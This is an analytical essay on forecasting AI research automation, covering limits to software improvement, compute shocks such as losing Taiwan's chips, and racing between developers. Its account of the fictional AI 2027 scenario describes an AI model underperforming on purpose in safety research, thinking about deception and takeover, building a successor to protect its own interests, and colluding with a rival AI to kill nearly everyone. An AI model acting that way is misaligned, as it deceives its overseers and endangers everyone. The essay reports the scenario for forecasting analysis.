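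This works only if everything else between two generations gets shorter too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it, and allows for part of the gain to be lost during that delay. If a company spends two weeks testing each new model before its researchers can use it, ten generations take at least 20 weeks, even if training takes no time. A company in a hurry could skip some testing, or improve its existing models with short rounds of fine-tuning. Training time and testing are therefore good reasons to doubt a takeoff lasting a few weeks, but they matter much less for one lasting two years.

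### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden estimated how much AI software could improve by comparing AI with people. If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a person who learns for 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, uses 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They assumed that the first AI to automate AI research would take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train. Software could then improve by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, before AI learned as efficiently as a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, they used a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

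The efficiency gap between AI and people would be smaller if the model that automated research took less compute to train. Kaplan has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An AI researcher trained with that much compute would be about 100 times less efficient than a person.

People are unlikely to be the best possible learners, so Davidson and Houlden also listed ways to improve on them.

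| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
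| Faster communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The first row has the widest range. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, whereas developers of language models have found it efficient to use about 20 pieces of data per parameter. Nobody knows whether this ratio also applies to brains.

The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because some of the rows may overlap, which leads to their total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first automated researcher. By comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a little under three orders of magnitude. The estimate is reasonable evidence that software won't stop improving just above the human level, but the upper end is close to speculation.

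In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls as software approaches its limit. With the model's median values, that limit is 44 doublings away and the first doubling takes 11 days. Doublings get slightly faster at first, taking about 10 days each after the first eight, but they take three weeks by the halfway point and about a year by three-quarters of the way. Software covers the first half of the distance in under nine months and needs more than two years for the next quarter. Growth therefore levels off long before software reaches its limit. Doubling the distance to the limit would extend the fast period without making its start much faster.

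Progress could also stall because one component can't be improved much further. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Similarly, if two steps of a training method use a lot of compute and AI can improve only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in rapid spurts, slowing after each one until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

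### Work that is hard to check and organisations that are slow to change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of that transformation. Even if AI discovers a drug in a day, the drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

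They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI research automation use the checkable kind, so their results could make AI look much closer to automating research than it is.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test of such research. AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they made little progress on the questions and were poor judges of what would count as publishable research. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. Still, the results match Epoch AI's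 finding that models stop at their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

The best reply is that AI can speed up its own development without any hospital or ministry adopting it. An AI company only has to change how it works, and these companies adopt their own tools very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that are useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own. Many improvements to algorithms are easy to check, since developers can measure whether a training run gets cheaper, and one of these improvements might be a method of learning that works just as well on messy problems.

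This is a good answer to the argument about organisations, at least for software progress. Slow adoption would still reduce the revenue that pays for new chips. Someone at the company also still has to approve large experiments and decide whether a new model is safe to use, and Davidson and Houlden's model includes no pauses for these decisions.

The reply is weaker against the chasm itself. If choosing a research direction is hard to check and AI stays bad at it, the loop runs short of good directions however fast AI can test them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same chips run more AI researchers from those that let AI take over tasks previously only people could do. As long as people still have to do some essential tasks, extra copies of the AI add less and less. The forecast therefore depends more on how fast AI's research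 taste improves than on how many AI researchers a company can run. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute over returns

Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company measure σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. They suggest using AI labour in place of people to make the experiment cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

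An experiment to distinguish between values of σ needs a large increase in labour. If a team gets four times the labour and the same chips, its research effort should rise 1.6 times with a σ of 0.5, 2 times with a σ of 1, and 2.3 times with a σ of 2.58. Differences between teams could easily hide gaps that small. With 100 times the labour, research effort should rise 2, 10 and 35 times, respectively. A company could not hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run that many AI agents.

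Measuring *r* takes longer because *r* depends on how quickly ideas run out. A company could keep one AI model working on the same training problem for months with a fixed set of chips, and record how much work each doubling of efficiency takes. If each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before, *r* is below 1 for that problem. Researchers could also retrain old models with new data, and new models with old data, to find out how much past progress came from better data. Testing old and new algorithms at several scales would show how much of that progress depended on having more chips.

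*From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use the early stages of self-improvement to predict where it levels off. Forecasters would have the same difficulty as with benchmarks, where early scores give a fair idea of the rate of improvement but almost no idea of where it will stop. An early acceleration would be strong evidence that *r* was above 1 at the time, but it could not show how long *r* would stay above 1.

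## Adjusting a forecast for disruptive events

Forecasts of AI research automation usually leave out wars, financial crashes and new laws. AI 2027's timelines assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project now assumes development as fast as is technically feasible, because it considers this more informative than guessing the odds of various slowdowns. Leaving out disruptions makes forecasts easier to compare, because two people who agree about the technology may disagree about the odds of a war. But a forecast of when automation will actually happen has to account for these events.

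### Weighting the cases

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will automate research by some date if nothing disrupts it, and a 30% chance if a serious shock comes first. If the shock has a 20% chance of happening, the overall probability is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

With these numbers, each increase of ten percentage points in the probability of a shock lowers the forecast by four points. The forecast would fall to 50% only if the probability of a shock reached 50%.

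The 20% has to refer to shocks that come early enough to affect the forecast. In August, Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A chip shortage that begins in 2031 cannot affect the 60%, and even if it stopped all progress, it could not reduce the 80% below 60%.

A reader can also easily make the same adjustment twice. Halstead's figures are already lower than the model's, but mainly to allow for errors in the model, so a reader still needs to allow for shocks. The AI Futures Model, however, already includes a gradual slowdown in the growth of compute, so only an earlier or sharper slowdown should count as a shock.

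### How a compute slowdown affects time horizons

Most shocks would delay AI by reducing the supply of compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a simple rule for the size of the delay, in which METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute.

They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is software efficiency. Software improves according to

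d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1 − β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *E* is compute for experiments, β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing by *A* shows that software's growth rate is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. That rate settles down when *A*<sup>β</sup> grows as fast as *E*<sup>λ</sup>, which means that *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. If training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

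growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The parameter γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so within the model γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and his co-authors tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised the horizon about 2.8-fold.

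This support for the rule is limited because the test covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. The line also flattened a little for the largest models, which suggests that each increase in compute may bring a smaller gain than the one before.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Their forecast had AI reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay was seven years, because AI would be further from that goal when the slowdown began. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay even for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

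Those dates are outdated because the calculation assumed that horizons double every seven months. At the pace Faisal reported in November 2026, the best models will go from week-long tasks to month-long tasks in about seven months, so a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect that increase.

The rule is still useful for a shock that starts now. Suppose horizons double every four months and the growth rate of compute halves, for example from fourfold a year to twofold. The doubling time becomes eight months. Going from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks (167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, which is about 27 months instead of 14.

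This calculation assumes that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen, because experiment compute is its only input to software progress and better AI researchers therefore cannot speed up that progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a variant that includes human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. In that variant, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

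AI labour can grow much faster than staff numbers. If human and AI labour together grew tenfold a year, then under the same variant, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would slow the horizon's growth by only about 28%. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that labour already matters a good deal, so 27 months is probably too long unless the flattening is serious.

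### Lost compute and slower growth

If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, suddenly losing half of it sets the company back six months. If growth then resumes at the old rate, every later milestone comes about six months late. A lasting cut in the growth rate delays distant milestones much more. If the rate halves, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was three years away takes six.

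An interruption causes less delay if chips keep arriving in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines an AI company that pauses while its compute continues to grow. The company restarts with more compute than it had when it stopped, so it makes faster progress toward later milestones than it otherwise would have. If compute grows fourfold a year and AI does not speed up the research, a milestone that was a year away arrives only about two months late after a six-month pause. The same calculation applies if a cyberattack or a power failure causes the interruption.

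Most supply shocks would leave existing chips running and reduce deliveries of new ones. A company that plans to quadruple its compute in a year has to add three times what it has. The table uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule and a normal doubling time of four months to show what happens if the company adds less.

| New compute delivered, as a share of the plan | Growth in compute that year | Doubling time of the horizon |
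|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4-fold | 4 months |
| 38% | 2.1-fold | 7 months |
| 25% | 1.75-fold | 10 months |
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 21 months |

The effect in the first few months would be smaller than this, because software would still be benefiting from earlier growth in compute.

### Losing Taiwan's chips

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that losing access to Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62%, which corresponds to the 38% row. AI depends on Taiwan even more than that figure suggests, so the 10% row may be closer for the AI industry as a whole. TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, handles nearly all the advanced manufacturing and packaging of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and expresses doubt that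 TSMC's investments in Arizona will make a meaningful difference in time.

A leading company could do better than the industry as a whole by outbidding others for the remaining chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's AI data centre chips at any one time. A company near the bottom of that range has much more room to increase its share than one near the top.

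Estimates of how long the shortage would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a blog post, cites one report's estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In the first case, growth in compute would slow for a year or two, and compute would then stay below its earlier trend. In the second, any forecast that relies on growing compute would fail.

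The blog post also cites the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030, though the post's author thinks the first figure is a bit high. In October 2025, a Metaculus question opened by casens (2022) showed a 12% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028. A month later, its page also listed a 40% chance of a full blockade by 2030. Continuum Economics puts the chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027 at 10%, and the chance of a temporary quarantine by China's coast guard at 10% to 20%.

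More recent evidence suggests that the near-term risk is lower. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Anti-corruption purges have delayed China's military preparations, and China's leaders want to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the risk to rise after the election if the governing party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

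Expert surveys give more alarming figures but are harder to use. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* describes a survey of nearly 450 people. The 70% is the share of experts who expect an attack, and each of them could expect one while putting its probability at only 55%. A Council on Foreign Relations panel gave a China-Taiwan crisis at least a 50% chance in 2026, but it gave 28 of its 30 scenarios odds that high.

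A reasonable estimate of the probability of a serious loss of Taiwanese chip supply is 5% to 10% by the end of 2027 and about 25% by the end of 2029. The 2029 estimate is lower than the market's because some invasions or blockades might end before doing lasting damage to chip production.

For now, a forecaster can use roughly the same odds of a war with China whether AI advances quickly or slowly. China wanted Taiwan long before it cared about advanced AI, and its regulators are considering whether to stop Chinese companies from having their chips made abroad, including at TSMC. AI forecasters who do include a war with China tend to assume instead that it would be about AI.

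### A fall in AI investment

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chip production could support the current growth of training compute until 2030, but only if investment continues. The report treats this as a major reason for uncertainty about future AI.

Investors could cause a severe slowdown without panicking. If a company quadrupled its compute last year and adds only the same amount again this year, it gets 25% of the new compute it needed to stay on trend, which is enough to lengthen the doubling time from four months to ten. If it buys half as much as last year, the doubling time becomes 17 months. Companies would keep running the chips they already have, so a slump would slow the growth of compute without reducing the total.

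Growth in AI capital spending will almost inevitably slow. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) expects that spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If it then doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in three years, about 7% of today's world economy. Forecasts that assume slower growth towards 2030 already account for this, so the shock to add is an early drop in spending, in 2027 or 2028.

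The evidence on how likely that is is mixed. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company keeps needing more compute than it planned for. But Bloomberg Economics points out that US stock prices and capital spending depend heavily on optimism about AI, and optimism can disappear faster than revenue. A 10% to 15% chance of a serious fall before the end of 2028 seems reasonable, but this is a guess rather than a figure from a model or a market.

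The risks of a slump and a war also overlap. Bloomberg Economics warns that a war over Taiwan could cause a market crash and a slump in investment. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that cuts off Taiwan's chips and a 20% chance of an investment slump. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 28%. If such a war always brought a slump, that chance would be only 20%, though the cases with a war would be worse.

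### Power shortages and other wars

A shortage of electricity would mainly delay new data centres, and so slow the growth of compute. The International AI Safety Report considers energy unlikely to stop that growth before the end of the decade, because companies are working to secure enough power for training runs of around 10 gigawatts. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that chips, not power, were in short supply. High electricity prices alone would rarely shut down a data centre. Epoch AI cites an estimate that powering an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip rents for over $15,000 a year.

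The 2026 war in Iran tested some of these assumptions. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This blocked about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Iran also hit data centres in the Gulf and threatened one that OpenAI's partners were building in the United Arab Emirates.

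In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long closure of the strait would probably not derail the growth of compute. TSMC spends less than 3% of its revenue on electricity, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories. Chipmakers could also outbid most other buyers of helium. Epoch AI was more worried about a loss of investment from the Gulf states, but estimated this investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, a small part of the total. Some planned data centres in Europe and Asia could also become too expensive to build.

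AI progress has shown no sign of serious damage since then. METR found in the autumn that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A regional war that leaves Taiwan alone therefore calls for little or no adjustment. A world war, however, could destroy data centres and reduce the compute that companies already have. About 40% of the experts surveyed for the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) foresee one within ten years. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China and the United States do not strike each other's homelands, so its figures do not cover this case. A world war involving China could well begin over Taiwan, so much of its probability is already included in the 25%.

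### Shocks that speed things up

A new training method can bring forecast dates forward. Suppose researchers find one that makes training ten times as efficient. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, this would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8, which equals roughly six months of progress when horizons double every four months. If growth then returned to its old rate, every later milestone would come about six months early. A method that made each further increase in compute more useful would bring distant milestones forward by much more.

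When a model comes out far above the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did, a one-off jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 15 points a year, a new model scores five points above that trend, and a milestone is 25 points beyond the new model. If the jump was a one-off and the index continues to rise at its earlier rate, the milestone is 20 months away. If the index is now rising twice as fast, the milestone is ten months away. One model is not enough to show which is right, and a forecaster who treats every jump as a new trend will keep predicting dates that are too early.

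In August, Halstead mentioned two things that could make progress faster than forecast. One was a rumoured "pretraining overhang", a backlog of gains available from the first stage of training, which could push progress above trend in 2026. The other was higher investment. The model's inputs dated from December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect more spending.

Ordinary new evidence can shift a forecast as much as a shock. The AI Futures Project's update in early 2026 moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, almost as long as the 20 months that other chipmakers might need to catch up with TSMC.

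Upward shocks can go into the same weighted average. In the first example, suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the probability of automation from 70% to 85%. If the harmful shock still has a 20% chance and the chance of neither is 70%, the result is 63.5%, compared with 62% before. Even this small increase may be too much, because the simulations already include cases in which AI improves unusually quickly, and the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible rules out a deliberate slowdown but not a breakthrough.

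### Adjusting a forecast for 2028

A forecaster can estimate the chance of automation after a shock by reading the undisturbed forecast at an earlier date. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028 without a shock. If deliveries of new compute fall to between 25% and 38% of the plan at the start of 2028, the table implies that the year will bring five to seven months of normal progress. AI at the end of 2028 would then be about where it would otherwise have been in the middle of the year, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 falls from 70% to roughly 55%.

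With a 20% chance of such a shock, the probability for the end of 2028 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 55% = 67%. The adjustment is only three points, because much of the progress would happen before the shock and companies would keep the chips they already had.

A forecast of superintelligence needs a larger adjustment if the takeoff lasts two years or more. The risk to Taiwan rises from 2028, when a takeoff could already be under way. An AI company that lost its supply of new chips then would have to continue with the chips it had. Whether its progress sped up or slowed down would depend mostly on whether *r* was still above 1.

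## How a race between developers changes the forecast

AI companies already compete, so recent trends in AI progress reflect some effects of racing. Fiercer competition could move forecast dates earlier or later.

### How rivalry speeds up research

Companies that fear being overtaken spend more. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. Nobody knows how much of this money investors would have spent without the competition.

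A company can also shift compute from customers to research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use the resources to speed up their research.

Companies often release a model a few months after they have it working, and they spend part of that time on safety tests. If researchers use the model internally in the meantime, skipping the tests brings the release forward but hardly speeds up research.

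Governments could pool resources. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States uses the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to raise the leading company's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. By Redwood Research's formula, this would make the company's software progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Stealing an AI mostly helps the developer that is behind. In the scenario, an AI that makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast would speed up China's research nearly as much if Chinese spies stole it. The theft changes the date when anyone first reaches superintelligence only if the thief overtakes the leader or the leader speeds up for fear of losing its lead.

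### How rivalry slows it down

Rivals also divide the available chips. If three companies have equal shares, their rivalry must triple the total compute for each to have as much as a single project would have had. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. China has less compute to divide, so splitting it up probably hinders developers more there.

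Secrecy leads companies to repeat experiments that a rival already knows will fail. Some of this duplication is useful, since separate teams may try ideas that a single project would dismiss. Security measures also take time and people. In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses some staff when the government demands security clearances, and the Chinese project eventually slows by 40% because of American cyberattacks and the defences against them.

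Export controls on chips hold back the follower, but they delay the first superintelligence only if the leader slows down because its lead is more secure. CFG, a think tank, treats the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is as separate dimensions in its scenarios. This is reasonable because nobody has measured whether the extra spending from rivalry speeds up progress more than the waste from rivalry slows it down.

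### AI 2027 up to the vote

At the start of the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and is six months behind. Its government starts merging the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.

| Date | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
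|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| August 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 25 (DeepCent: 10) |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 |

By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When the team adds random noise to the model, it does better on some safety research, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call for it.

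In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks the evidence against the model in October, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and stopping could give China the lead. A summary of the scenario adds that the committee members would lose a great deal of power if they slowed the research.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind and China offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

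In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. The progress multiplier falls from 70 to 20, and DeepCent catches up by December. But the government has merged the American projects, so OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute and slowly pulls ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150 in February 2028. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, this time with an AI that shares its makers' goals, though a small committee controls the AI.

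The slowdown delays superintelligence by four months. OpenBrain spends about three of those months getting back to Agent-4's level, which it reaches in January with Safer-2. It then takes three more months to reach superintelligence, compared with two in the race ending, even though it now has two and a half times the share of the world's compute.

### What came from the model

The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland covers a single company and leaves out rivals, theft and votes. Lifland told AXRP that it influenced the spacing of the milestones in the story. Otherwise it mainly served to explain the forecasters' reasoning, because changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of rewriting. Some numbers also differ between the two, such as the multiplier for a superhuman coder, which is 5 in the forecast and 4 in the story.

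According to AI 2027, the writers began with the race ending and then added a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same premises. They chose the size of China's lag, the fall from 70 to 20, the length of the slowdown and the success of the safety work. Lifland said they tried to write an ending that would still go well if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but they had trouble finding realistic politics for it.

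The four months between the endings are also tiny compared with the forecast's uncertainty, which spans decades. The forecast assumes no slowdown, yet its median date for superintelligence is the one in the slowdown ending.

### What a lead is worth

A leader that wants to stay ahead can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. If the follower covers the remaining ground as fast as the leader did, a seven-month lead allows a seven-month pause. If the follower has fewer chips and moves at half that speed, the pause can last 14 months. OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead in about two months, partly because it returns to a weaker model.

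If the follower always stays seven months behind the leader, the gap in ability between them grows as AI speeds up research. The table uses Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year and assumes that half of all progress comes from software. It also uses Epoch AI's estimate that the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| What a seven-month lead amounts to | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 5 |
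|---|---|---|
| Software research at human speed | 7 months | 35 months |
| Advantage in software efficiency | 3.8 times | About 825 times |
| Total progress, including compute | 7 months | 21 months |
| Gap on the index | 8 points | About 25 points |

Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. With a multiplier of 5, the follower would be three times that far behind. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because they don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

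In AI 2027, China's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks by two-thirds in calendar time, while the gap in ability, measured in human-speed research, roughly quadruples. In mid-2026 China is six months behind, which amounts to about nine months of research at human speed. By August 2027 it is only two months behind, but those two months contain almost three years of human-speed research if OpenBrain's research multiplier rose steadily from 4 in March to 25 in August.

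This makes a pause harder to agree on, because the leader has more to gain from each extra month and the follower has more reason to fear being left behind. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

### How far ahead American companies are

According to Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

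Reports from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Ahmed blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

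Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. The entrepreneur Qi (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions. Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. When two models both score near the maximum on a test, one can be only 3% behind and still lag by many months.

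Qi also suspects that AI-assisted research is helping American companies widen their lead. A rising multiplier would have that effect, but new tests and new American releases could produce the same pattern, so it is too early to tell.

Seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the current gap between released models, but the gap between the models that companies use internally could be larger. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI released o1, a similar model, but that OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

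An American company's nearest rival is another American company, which is much closer to it than any Chinese company is. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both score 62 on the revised index, three points behind Fable 5.2. If Anthropic paused today, OpenAI or Google would probably catch up well before any Chinese company did. AI 2027 largely avoids this problem by giving OpenBrain a longer lead over other American companies, which in July 2027 are still only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain's main worry is therefore DeepCent, a Chinese company.

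### A formal model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

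A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

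*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The table gives the chance of disaster in this case and in two others, with μ set to 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More information also increases the danger, because teams that know where they stand can work out when cutting safety is to their advantage. But adding teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

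When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Doubling the lead doubles the safety level, up to that limit, which expresses the argument about pauses mathematically.

In the model, the teams' scores determine which one wins, but not when. If every team cuts safety equally, the same team still wins. Each team's capability is also fixed, so teams can't buy more chips, steal an AI model or use AI to speed up research. The model gives a reason to expect less testing in a close race, but forecasters can't use it to work out how many months to subtract from a predicted date.

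### Do companies put research before products?

FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) objected that the AI 2027 scenario needs at least one company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. OpenAI, the most likely candidate, was talking more about consumer revenue. If companies compete mainly for customers, a fierce race could leave less compute for research.

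FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on using coding agents to speed up its own research. OpenAI had moved towards video and shopping, Google DeepMind had changed little, and xAI and Meta were working on companions and other consumer features. FutureSearch considered a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* less likely because Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety.

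The objection has weakened since then. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in research compute for internal coding and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled both suggest that internal research has become a priority. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also notes that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026. Anthropic held the model back for safety, but there is no sign that it has slowed its research.

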